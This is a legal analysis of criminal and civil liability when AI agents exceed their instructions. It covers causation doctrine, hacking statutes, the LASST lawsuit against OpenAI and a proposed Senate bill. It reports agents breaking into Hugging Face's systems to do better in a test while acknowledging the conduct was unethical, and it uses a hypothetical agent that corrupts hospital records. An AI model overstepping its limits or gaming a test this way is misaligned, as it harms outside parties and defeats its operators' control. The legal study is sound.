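Most companies that don't look are probably less calculating, and put the test off for one release, then for the next. Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, argues that existing doctrine covers people who consciously try to stay ignorant but not those who recklessly let their ignorance continue. He proposes the Iterated Reckless Ignorance Principle to cover the second group. It would fit a developer that skipped the same test before every release, although a prosecutor would still need to show that somebody realised each time what they might be missing.

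### Negligence failures

A developer's ignorance of a risk isn't always suspicious. Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which the ordinary elements of negligence don't identify a human who is liable for harm that AI caused. They blame the unpredictability of these systems, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed, and the weakness of human supervision. People supervising an automated system stop paying attention, and may have only seconds to react.

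The account fits a developer that tested its agent thoroughly and was still surprised. It's a less convincing defence of a developer that never tested, because that developer could have found out much of what it didn't foresee.

Giannini and Kwik compare three countries' remedies, two of them written for self-driving cars:

- **Singapore:** A government committee proposed in 2018 to punish anyone who creates a risk by making, altering or using a computer program rashly or negligently, even if no harm follows. A second offence would cover people who knowingly fail to take reasonable steps when a program in their care is likely to cause injury, danger or "annoyance". Giannini and Kwik think it far too broad.
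- **France:** Since 2021, the law has excused the driver while an automated system is properly in control. The manufacturer can be guilty if the car injures somebody and the prosecutor proves fault.
- **United Kingdom:** The Law Commissions proposed in 2022 to excuse the person in the driving seat and to make it a crime for the companies responsible to withhold safety information from regulators or misrepresent it. The offence would be more serious if somebody died or suffered serious injury.

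The British proposal is the most useful for an untested agent. Under it, a prosecutor would have to prove what the company told the regulator, which is much easier than proving what it foresaw about a stranger's death. Parliament enacted offences of this kind in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but only for vehicles.

Giannini and Kwik recommend compulsory training and a licence for users, so that nobody can plead ignorance of how the system works. That would help with a careless deployer, but not with a developer that had no test results to include in the training.

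### Does the law reward companies that do not test?

If a developer tests a dangerous agent and publishes the results, and the agent then causes a death, those results may be the prosecutor's best evidence. A developer that released an equally dangerous agent without testing it can say that it had no idea of the risk. Rebecca Williams, in evidence to the House of Lords that Giannini and Kwik quote, warned that the law gives people "a great incentive" to avoid finding out what a system is doing.

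Developers have an incentive not to test for risks, but it is easy to exaggerate. A company that avoids a test because it fears the result already suspects a danger, and its emails may prove it. Tests can help the defence by showing that the risk was small or that the company fixed what it found. Not knowing about a risk is also a weak defence to a civil claim.

The more direct answer is to make testing and reporting compulsory, so that a company breaks the law by not looking. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all move in this direction. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

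| Law | In force? | Main duties | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Since January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Civil, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | From January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Civil, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
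| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Evaluate models, including by adversarial testing; report serious incidents | Administrative, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these penalties is criminal, though lying in a report might be a crime. New York, for example, already makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement.

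The laws also leave out much of the hospital case. They apply to developers of the most powerful models, not to a firm that buys an agent to restore backups. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so a developer could comply without testing for break-ins at a single hospital. If the developer lost control of such a model and somebody died as a result, it would have to report the incident, but only after the death. The EU has separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, including some for deployers, but it has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

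Regulators in other professions can also stop people from practising. CMS's *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal* reports that Rose's regulator suspended her after she won her appeal. AI developers don't need a professional licence, so they don't face this sanction.

Releasing an untested agent might still be a crime in England under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their business, as far as is reasonably practicable. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone foresaw a death. Kuddus had pleaded guilty to an offence under this Act and received a five-month sentence, and the Court of Appeal stressed that owners can't avoid such charges by keeping themselves "unsighted". Nobody has used the Act against the developer of an agent like this one, and a court might doubt that restoring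 backups creates a risk to anyone's health. But if the Act did apply, the developer would have to show that further precautions weren't reasonably practicable, which would be hard if it had never run a test.

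## Does the agent's own choice break the link between release and harm?

To convict the deployer of manslaughter in the hospital case, the prosecutor must prove that the deployer was at fault and that its conduct caused the patient's death. The defence would say that the agent caused the death by choosing to enter a server that was off limits under its instructions.

Starting the agent easily passes the but-for test, the first part of the causation test, because nobody else was going to corrupt the hospital's records that night. It is harder to show that removing the approval step passes. Reviewers may grow inattentive, which Bo (2022), in *Are programmers in or 'out of' control*, calls automation bias. If the deployer's reviewers used to approve whatever the agent proposed, the agent might have reached the hospital even with the approval step in place. The prosecutor would want logs showing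 that the reviewers had refused similar requests.

The but-for test is also far too broad, since even the company that made the server's chips meets it. Courts therefore add a test of legal causation. In England, the conduct must be more than a minimal cause of the death, and no later event may have broken the chain of causation.

### When a person's choice breaks the chain

Another person's decision is the later event most likely to break the chain of causation. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, summarises one such case in *Kennedy, Simon*. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who paid him, injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Bosque knew what he was taking and chose to take it, so in law Kennedy had not caused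 his death.

The judges relied on *Causation in the Law*, in which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility.

This rule can protect even a defendant who wants the victim dead. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), Field had pretended to love a retired teacher, Peter Farquhar, and stood to inherit from him. Farquhar died after taking whisky and a sedative. Field had supplied the whisky and, the jury found, intended him to die. The Court of Appeal quashed the murder conviction, partly because Field's secret intention did not make Farquhar's decision to drink any less free, deliberate or informed. The UK's highest court unanimously agreed in December 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin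 Field murder case*. Field now faces a retrial. Prosecutors could still establish murder by proving that he secretly gave Farquhar the sedative, because Farquhar could not then have made an informed choice to drink the whisky.

If courts treated an agent's choice like Farquhar's, the deployer could not be guilty of killing the patient, however reckless it had been.

### Is an agent's choice free, deliberate and informed?

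The defence has some basis for arguing that the agent's own choice breaks the link. An agent that plans a break-in over several hours acts deliberately in any ordinary sense, and it may understand what it is doing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the reasoning of some agents in that attack showed that they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical".

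But the rule in *Kennedy* applies to the choices of informed adults of sound mind, with exceptions for children and others who are not fully responsible for their actions. A clever nine-year-old can plan a theft, know that it is wrong and carry it out, yet the adult who sent him can't use the child's choice as a defence. (The law may treat the adult as the thief, under the separate rule of innocent agency.) An intelligent choice therefore breaks the link only if the law can hold whoever made it responsible, and it can't hold an AI agent responsible.

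The rule in *Kennedy* exists to let adults make their own decisions and to make them answer for the results. An agent can't answer for anything, so treating its decision like an adult's would serve only half of that purpose. This is a better argument for holding that the agent's decision doesn't break the chain than the argument that otherwise nobody would be guilty. *Kennedy* itself left a death for which nobody was guilty of homicide, because Bosque committed no crime by injecting himself.

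Some academic lawyers, including Andrew Simester, emphasise that the rule also protects defendants from liability for acts that aren't truly theirs. The deployer could fairly object that it never chose the hospital, but other rules already deal with that objection. The prosecutor still has to prove the deployer's state of mind, and a freakish enough event can break the chain of causation even if no person chose it.

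No English appeal court seems to have decided the point. If this reasoning is right, though, a deployer is more exposed to criminal liability than a company that hires a person. Suppose the deployer had given the same job to a freelance engineer who had broken into other people's systems before. If he chose to enter the hospital's server and alter its records, his decision would probably break the chain of causation, whereas on this reasoning the agent's would not.

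A client can normally expect a freelancer to obey the law, because the freelancer will be punished if he doesn't. A deployer has no such reason to trust an agent, particularly after reading test results that show it exceeding its instructions. The two cases therefore differ, even though the freelancer may be the more dangerous of the two.

The contrast between the freelancer and the agent is weaker in America. The *Model Penal Code* has no fixed rule about human choices, so a jury might hold the company responsible for the freelancer's break-in too. Under New Jersey's version, courts must consider whether the result was too "dependent on another's volitional act", so a judge there would have to decide whether software can be "another".

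### Freak events

If the agent's choice doesn't count as a person's, it looks more like an animal's behaviour or a storm. Such events don't normally break the chain of causation between release and harm, but extraordinary ones can.

The leading English discussion is in *Empress Car* (1998). A company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river, and the tap had no lock. Somebody, perhaps a vandal, opened it overnight. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution. Lord Hoffmann distinguished ordinary events, which leave the defendant responsible, from extraordinary ones, which may not. He treated vandalism as ordinary and a terrorist attack as extraordinary. An event can be ordinary even if the defendant couldn't have foreseen that it would happen to him or take that particular form.

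On that approach, the low rate in the developer's tests doesn't decide whether the agent's intrusion was extraordinary. Pipes seldom burst on any given night, but a burst pipe isn't extraordinary. By late 2026, an agent entering someone else's server was a known kind of accident, and this deployer had read about it in its own agent's test results.

*Empress Car* needs to be applied with care, because the company's offence required no mental element. In *Kennedy*, the House of Lords confined the reasoning to that setting and refused to let it weaken the rule that an adult's free choice breaks the causal link. This objection to relying on *Empress Car* has much less force when the intervening choice is a machine's, but a court trying a manslaughter case would still probably ask what was reasonably foreseeable.

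Section 2.03 of the *Model Penal Code* gives more detailed instructions. For a crime of recklessness, the actual result must fall within the risk of which the defendant was aware. There are two main exceptions:

- The result differs only because it affected a different person or different property, or because it was less serious than the expected harm.
- The result involves the same kind of harm as the defendant expected, and is not "too remote or accidental" to bear on his guilt.

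The damage to the records meets this requirement because the agent's tests warned of damage to some outside system. Causation is much harder to establish for the death. The first exception covers harm less serious than the defendant foresaw, but not harm that is more serious, and a death isn't the same kind of harm as a corrupted file. A deployer that foresaw only damaged files therefore hasn't recklessly caused a death under the code.

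A prosecutor who has already proved awareness of a risk to life can use the same evidence to answer most of the causation questions in this section. The remaining question is whether the death is too remote from the release. If a nurse reads the corrupted record and gives a fatal dose, the connection is close. If the hospital evacuates its wards as a precaution and an ambulance crashes on the way, a jury might well think the death too accidental to attribute to the release.

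### The hours after release

The patient may die many hours after the deployer starts the agent. That delay doesn't break the chain of causation, but anyone who sees what the agent is doing during that time and lets it continue may be to blame for that too.

James Miller, a squatter in a house in Birmingham, fell asleep holding a lit cigarette. He woke to find the mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. Dropping the cigarette was an accident, and ignoring the mattress was an omission, which is not normally a crime. But in *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, holding that someone who realises he has created a danger must take the steps within his power to counteract it. Miller could at least have called the fire brigade, though he didn't have to put the fire out himself.

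Massachusetts has a similar rule. In *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), two people living in a disused warehouse accidentally started a fire with a candle and left without reporting it. Six firefighters died. The state's highest court allowed manslaughter charges to go ahead, holding that anyone who creates a risk to life must take reasonable steps to reduce it.

Suppose a manager at the deployer removed the approval step and later sees in the logs that the agent is inside the hospital's server. *Miller* requires her to stop the agent and cancel its passwords, and probably to telephone the hospital. The call may matter most, because stopping the agent doesn't repair records it has already changed, but a hospital that has been warned can check doses against paper notes. If she does nothing, the prosecutor can rely on what she knew after reading the logs, which is much more damaging to her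 than what she foresaw when she removed the approval step.

The prosecutor must still prove that a warning would have saved the patient. If the patient had already received the fatal dose, the defendant's silence didn't cause the death, even if it was disgraceful.

*Miller* applies less clearly to an on-call engineer who had no part in the release, because he didn't create the danger, but his job may still impose a duty to act. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a gatekeeper at a railway crossing went to lunch and left the gate open, and a train killed a man on a cart. The gatekeeper was guilty of manslaughter because the railway paid him to keep the gate shut. An engineer whose job is to stop runaway agents is in much the same position.

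Whether these duties require the defendant to have noticed the danger depends on the offence. For arson, Miller had to be aware of the fire. In *R v Evans* (2009), a woman gave heroin to her half-sister, who injected herself, fell ill and died. Under *Kennedy*, supplying the drug had not caused the death, but the Court of Appeal upheld a manslaughter conviction because Evans failed to get help when she knew, or ought to have known, that her half-sister's life was in danger. A deployer that never looks at its logs could therefore breach the duty if the danger to life was obvious enough.

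OpenAI did the kind of thing *Miller* requires when it took its compromised server offline in July 2026. But resuming the tests two days later was a new act, and a court would judge it by what the people responsible knew by then.

### Who caused what?

Several people can cause the same death. Bo, writing about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, argues that programmers' control begins when they design a system and continues while others use it. In Bo's view, a harm is in principle attributable to programmers if they could foresee the risk and preventing it was part of their job.

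A programmer's responsibility depends largely on what he could foresee and control. If he designs a faulty algorithm, he may be responsible for the crash it causes. If an outside company mislabelled the training data, he arguably couldn't foresee the mistake. If users can change how the machine makes moral choices, control over those choices passes to them. If the machine is hacked, his responsibility depends on whether he should have anticipated the attack and guarded against it.

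Applied to the hospital case, and treating the engineer who typed the instruction as the user, the contributions look roughly like this:

| Who | Contribution | Strength of the causal link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Built and supplied an agent that sometimes enters outside systems | Real, but the deployer's informed decision may break it |
| Deployer | Removed the approval step and put the agent to work | Strongest, if reviewers would have stopped the agent |
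| User | Told it to restore the backups and touch nothing else | Real but slight, unless he knew of the danger |
| Hospital | Perhaps left its server poorly protected, and relied on the records | Unlikely to relieve anybody else |
| Patient | Nothing | None |

Keeping an agent out of other people's systems is surely part of a developer's job, and the developer's own tests revealed the risk, so both of Bo's conditions seem to hold. But the developer published those tests, and the deployer read them before deciding not to require approval. A court might treat that choice by informed adults as breaking the chain of causation, as Bosque's choice did. It might also decide that both companies caused the death, because the deployer, unlike Bosque, was risking someone else's life.

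If a developer hid the results, the deployer's decision would not be informed, so the chain of causation from the developer to the patient's harm would probably hold. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to publish bad results, which partly offsets their incentive not to look for them.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital's staff. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because the record is wrong has not made an informed choice. English courts also seldom find that poor medical treatment breaks the chain of causation. To do so, the treatment must be so independent of the original wrong that it makes that wrong insignificant.

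On Bo's account, causation depends on what a programmer could foresee, so it overlaps heavily with negligence, and the same evidence may settle both. Bo acknowledges that such theories bring culpability into the test of causation. A developer that knew its agent exceeded its instructions would then get little separate protection from the causation requirement.

### The nearest human

In practice, prosecutors may never try to divide the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

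Uber had contributed substantially to the crash. Its software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. The company had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one. Five days before the crash, an Uber manager had warned executives by email that the cars were routinely in accidents.

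Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Endangerment requires only a risk, so no criminal court decided who had killed Herzberg.

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving his own Tesla in Gardena, California, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. The car left a motorway, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit another car, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad but not Tesla. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation.

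In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

Both cases fit her prediction about who gets the blame, but fit less well with the idea that the blame is misplaced. Vasquez and Riad each had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, and Autopilot was never supposed to drive unsupervised. The Tempe case seems unfair because nobody else faced a charge, even though Uber had left one person alone with a task that people are known to do badly.

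A manufacturer can share the blame with the driver. In August 2025, a Florida jury hearing a civil claim over another fatal Autopilot crash assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Criminal juries can't divide guilt into percentages, which may be one reason prosecutors prefer to charge whoever is simplest to prosecute.

Legislators can also shift blame deliberately, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does by excusing the person in a car that is driving itself. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on AI agents, describes responsibility as passing to the manufacturer or software developer, but the Act doesn't make the company guilty of the dangerous driving that the person would otherwise have committed.

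Interface recommends a similar shift for agents, with developers bearing more responsibility as users lose control. That suits an agent whose user can't intervene, but it fits the hospital case less well because the deployer gave up control voluntarily.

When the deployer removed the approval step, it also removed the person most likely to be blamed. The nearest human left is the engineer who started the agent, and the evidence leads from that engineer to whoever changed the settings. If companies respond by restoring a reviewer who must approve hundreds of actions an hour, that reviewer will be in the position Elish describes, taking the blame for a system they have little control over.

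### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that somebody else was partly at fault.

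The nonprofit LASST relies on the section in its suit over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, but this is a civil case in which LASST seeks court orders. The section applies to harm "to the plaintiff", and the injury LASST claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. OpenAI could object that the section doesn't cover this kind of harm.

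The section also doesn't apply in criminal trials, because it refers to a "plaintiff", someone who brings a civil claim. Causation is an element of homicide, and the US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. A criminal law that stopped a defendant from disputing causation, or told the jury to presume it, could violate that requirement.

The deployer's lawyer could therefore still argue to a criminal jury in California that the agent caused the harm. The judge would have to decide whether an agent's choice can break the chain of causation at all, and the prosecutor would have the stronger argument that it cannot. A legislature that wanted certainty could define a new offence under which an AI agent's acts never count as an independent cause, though the prosecutor would still have to prove the deployer's state of mind.

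## Why does reckless deployment often fall outside hacking law?

A driver who knows he is dangerously tired, falls asleep and crashes through the wall of a house may be guilty of manslaughter if he kills somebody inside. He isn't guilty of criminal trespass, because that requires him to know that he is entering without permission. The deployer in the hospital case has much the same defence to a hacking charge.

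Hacking offences specify the wrongful act, which is entering or interfering with a computer without permission, and they usually require the defendant to intend that act or know that it is unauthorised. The deployer knew its agent might enter an outside system, but it neither wanted that to happen nor knew that it would. Hacking may therefore be one of the hardest charges to prove against the people who released the agent, even though it best describes what the agent did. In a homicide case, the prosecutor can point to the removal of the approval step and argue about the risk it created, because people can commit homicide in almost any way.

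### Where American law requires intent

The main US federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Four of its offences might apply to a deployer, and they cover practically any computer connected to the internet.

| Offence | What the defendant must do | Mental element for the damage | Maximum for a first offence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access, and obtain information | No damage necessary | One year, or five in serious cases |
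| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command that causes damage | Intent | Ten years, or life if somebody dies |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage | Recklessness | Five years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss | None | One year |

Recklessness is enough only under (a)(5)(B), and only for the damage. The prosecutor still has to prove that the defendant intended the access. The offence therefore covers a hacker who breaks into a server to look around and recklessly wipes a database, but not a deployer that never meant to enter the server. Under (a)(5)(C), the prosecutor doesn't have to prove the defendant's state of mind about the damage, but must still prove that the access was intentional.

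Paragraph (a)(5)(A) doesn't require unauthorised access, so the deployer's command to its agent might count as the transmission. But the deployer must also have intended the damage, and it had told the agent to touch nothing else. Each of the four offences therefore requires the deployer to have intended something it was trying to avoid.

A defendant who recklessly causes a death, such as the patient's, can receive a life sentence under the CFAA only if he caused it by committing the offence in (a)(5)(A). The prosecutor must therefore prove that he meant to damage a computer, even though recklessness is enough for the death itself.

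An agent can also overreach without committing unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules, but the Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information for other purposes. Similarly, if the client had given the maintenance agent a password for its whole network and told it to use only the backups, the agent would have disobeyed its instructions by reading the payroll files, but perhaps not broken the CFAA. The Court left open whether contracts and policies can limit access or only technical barriers can. The deployer can't rely on that uncertainty for the hospital's server, because nobody had given the agent any access there.

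### The Justice Department's policy

According to Johnson, the Justice Department's charging policy also requires federal prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, "at the time of the defendant's conduct", of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

Timing matters a great deal when an agent acts hours after its release. When the deployer removed the approval step and started the agent, it hadn't entered the hospital's server, so there was no unauthorised access for anyone to know about. The position changes if a manager later reads the logs, sees where the agent is and tells it to finish the job, because she then knows the relevant facts and is using the agent to continue the access. If she reads the logs and does nothing, the prosecutor would have to argue that failing to end an access counts as accessing, which is much more doubtful.

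Under the policy, prosecutors should also not charge people for good-faith security research. This exception would fit the attack on Hugging Face badly. It protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, and who take care to avoid harm. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability at the time, but its agents broke into Hugging Face to do better in that test.

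The policy is only guidance for prosecutors and doesn't bind the courts. The department can rewrite it, but the word "intentionally" would remain in the statute.

### A worm that spread too fast

The closest American precedent for a program that did more than its author wanted is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In autumn 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm to demonstrate how poor security was on the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. This one exploited bugs in two common programs, took advantage of computers that trusted one another, and guessed passwords. On November 2, Morris released it from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin.

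Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without disrupting the computers it reached. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally did not install another if the computer reported one. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their computers always report a copy, so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed to a halt or crashed. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

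A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he intended to stop people using their computers. At the time, the offence applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage or prevents their use, with losses of at least $1,000.

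The appeal court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. It relied partly on the law's punctuation and partly on its history. The 1984 version had repeated the mental element before the words about damage, and Congress dropped the repetition in 1986. The court also rejected Morris's argument that he had merely exceeded his authority on a network he was allowed to use, because he had exploited flaws in programs instead of using them for their purpose and had designed the worm to reach computers on which he had no account.

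A prosecutor in the hospital case could rely on this decision. Morris was guilty even though his program entered computers by itself, he hadn't individually chosen them, and he had tried to prevent the damage it did. If the deployer had meant for its agent to break into outside systems, the deployer couldn't escape conviction by saying that it never picked the hospital or that it wanted the records left intact.

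But Morris wrote his program to break into other people's computers. The worm went wrong only in how much damage it did, whereas the maintenance agent went wrong by entering the hospital's server. A closer parallel would be a student who wrote a program to copy his own files, heard from a friend that it sometimes broke into strangers' computers, and ran it anyway. *Morris* doesn't decide whether that student is guilty, but the legislative history it recounts favours him. In 1986, Congress raised the mental element for access from knowledge to intent because it didn't want to punish people who stumble into somebody else's files. The Senate committee behind the change said it was targeting intentional rather than careless access.

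### Knowing that an act is unauthorised

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 puts more weight on knowledge. Three of its offences are relevant:

- **Section 1** applies to a person who makes a computer do something with intent to secure access to a program or data, and who knows that the access is unauthorised. The attempt need not succeed, and the person need not have a particular computer in mind. The maximum is two years in prison.
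- **Section 3** applies to a person who does an act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorised, and intends to impair a computer, a program or data or is reckless about doing so. The maximum is ten years.
- **Section 3ZA**, which Parliament added in 2015, applies to a person who does an act he knows is unauthorised, if it causes or creates a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. He must intend such damage or be reckless about it. The maximum is fourteen years, or life in the gravest cases, including those involving loss of life.

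A prosecutor would want to use section 3ZA in the hospital case because it covers deaths and the disruption of health services, recklessness about the damage is enough, and the defendant's act need not be the only or main cause. Under both section 3 and section 3ZA, causing an act counts as doing it, so the deployer couldn't object that the agent, rather than the deployer, altered the records.

All three offences still require knowledge, and whichever act the prosecutor chooses, the deployer probably lacked it. If the act is starting the agent, the deployer knew it had its client's permission. If the act is altering the hospital's records, the deployer caused an unauthorised act, but when it started the agent it knew only that something like this might happen. An English court would also struggle to infer knowledge from wilful blindness, because the deployer had read the test results rather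 than avoiding them.

The position would be different if the deployer had told the agent to get the backups from any server it could reach. Section 1 doesn't require a particular target, so intending to enter other people's systems would be enough, as long as the deployer knew it had no permission.

### LASST's suit against OpenAI

The first attempt to apply a hacking law to an AI company's agents is a civil case. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Constantin cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

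LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's main computer crime law. Its complaint, which Bot Mutiny describes in detail, alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused computers it had no right to enter "to be accessed". It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code such as a virus.

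Section 502 is easier to apply to a developer than the CFAA because it covers causing access, while the CFAA's offences refer to a person who "accesses" a computer. LASST therefore doesn't need to argue that releasing an agent is the same as entering a server, but it must prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Under California's Penal Code, that means OpenAI knew the facts that bring its conduct within the offence, whether or not it knew the conduct was illegal. State law also bars OpenAI from arguing in its defence that its agents acted autonomously, but that rule doesn't establish the knowledge that LASST still has to prove.

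*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that one of LASST's two allegations about knowledge is that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, one agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", which is evidence of knowledge in the everyday sense. But a court would have to treat an agent's knowledge as the company's, and no court is known to have done so.

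The other allegation is that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". This argument is more conventional, but the evidence so far leaves much of it unproven. Resuming the tests in July after repairing the compromised server may have been reckless, but it doesn't look much like deliberately avoiding the truth.

LASST also alleges, according to Lotz, that OpenAI switched off its agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. If staff knew the agents could not succeed legitimately, they had more reason to expect cheating, but they would still have needed to expect that the cheating would involve a break-in at another company. METR and Redwood's finding that the agents could already produce answers makes this allegation harder to prove.

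Another difficulty for LASST is that nobody attacked its computers. Section 502 allows the owner of a computer to sue, but Hugging Face has not done so. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another law if it has lost money or property as a result. The hours its staff spent on briefings may count as such a loss, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes sue after diverting staff time to deal with a threat to its mission. That time must be separate from work on the lawsuit.

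Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, called the suit "completely without merit". LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, including through its agents.

Such an order would have the same problem as the statute. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company, LASST would have to prove that OpenAI had knowingly caused it. That would be easier after a second incident, especially if a judge had already ruled on what OpenAI knew the first time. A ruling for LASST wouldn't convict anyone, but California prosecutors could cite its interpretation of section 502 in a criminal case.

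### Lawyers disagree about repeated break-ins

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju thinks repeated incidents make a charge more plausible because companies can no longer claim to be surprised, though he acknowledges that applying the CFAA to agents could be complicated.

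Neither lawyer doubts that the CFAA covers a criminal who uses an AI system to hack. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on a Senate hearing, gives an example from Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos. An AI model guided an attacker into the control network of a water utility and attacked its login credentials more than 2,800 times. The attacker wanted to get in, so the usual offences clearly apply.

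Bailey has the better reading of the statute when a company didn't want a break-in. Repeated incidents show that the company knows what its agents can do, but liability under the CFAA requires that it intended the access. The charging policy also requires that it was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Similarly, a locksmith who sells lock picks knows that some of his customers may be burglars, but he doesn't intend to enter anyone's house.

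Kajunju's argument would be much stronger if break-ins were frequent. Many courts treat a person as intending a result they know is practically certain. Suppose a laboratory's agents escaped and entered another company's servers in eight of ten runs of the same test. If the laboratory ran the test again unchanged, it could hardly claim that it was only taking a risk. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents, but that total includes much more than break-ins and doesn't show how often any particular test leads to one.

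Paul Ohm compared the reports on OpenAI to a confession, but he is more cautious about the offence itself. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he thinks criminal law has a place, but that hacking statutes may not reach far, because prosecutors must show intent and legislators had human offenders in mind when they chose that test. He recommended holding AI developers strictly liable, which doesn't require proof of fault, and also pointed to civil claims and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices.

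### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the CFAA instead. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. On the same day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

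According to 葉, the bill would amend the CFAA and create criminal and civil liability for two groups:

| Who | Fault the bill would require |
| --- | --- |
| Operators, who run an agent | Knowing that the agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss |
| Developers, who build it | Failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking, when they knew or should have known that the agent was capable of it |

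The rule for operators could be read in two ways. If an operator must know that damage will happen, the deployer in the hospital case would probably not be guilty, because it knew only of a small risk. If an operator need only run an agent knowingly and be reckless about the damage, the deployer could be guilty, provided the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. Hawley's own description supports the second reading, since Roll Call reports that he wants users to be liable for "reckless deployment" and AI firms for reckless design.

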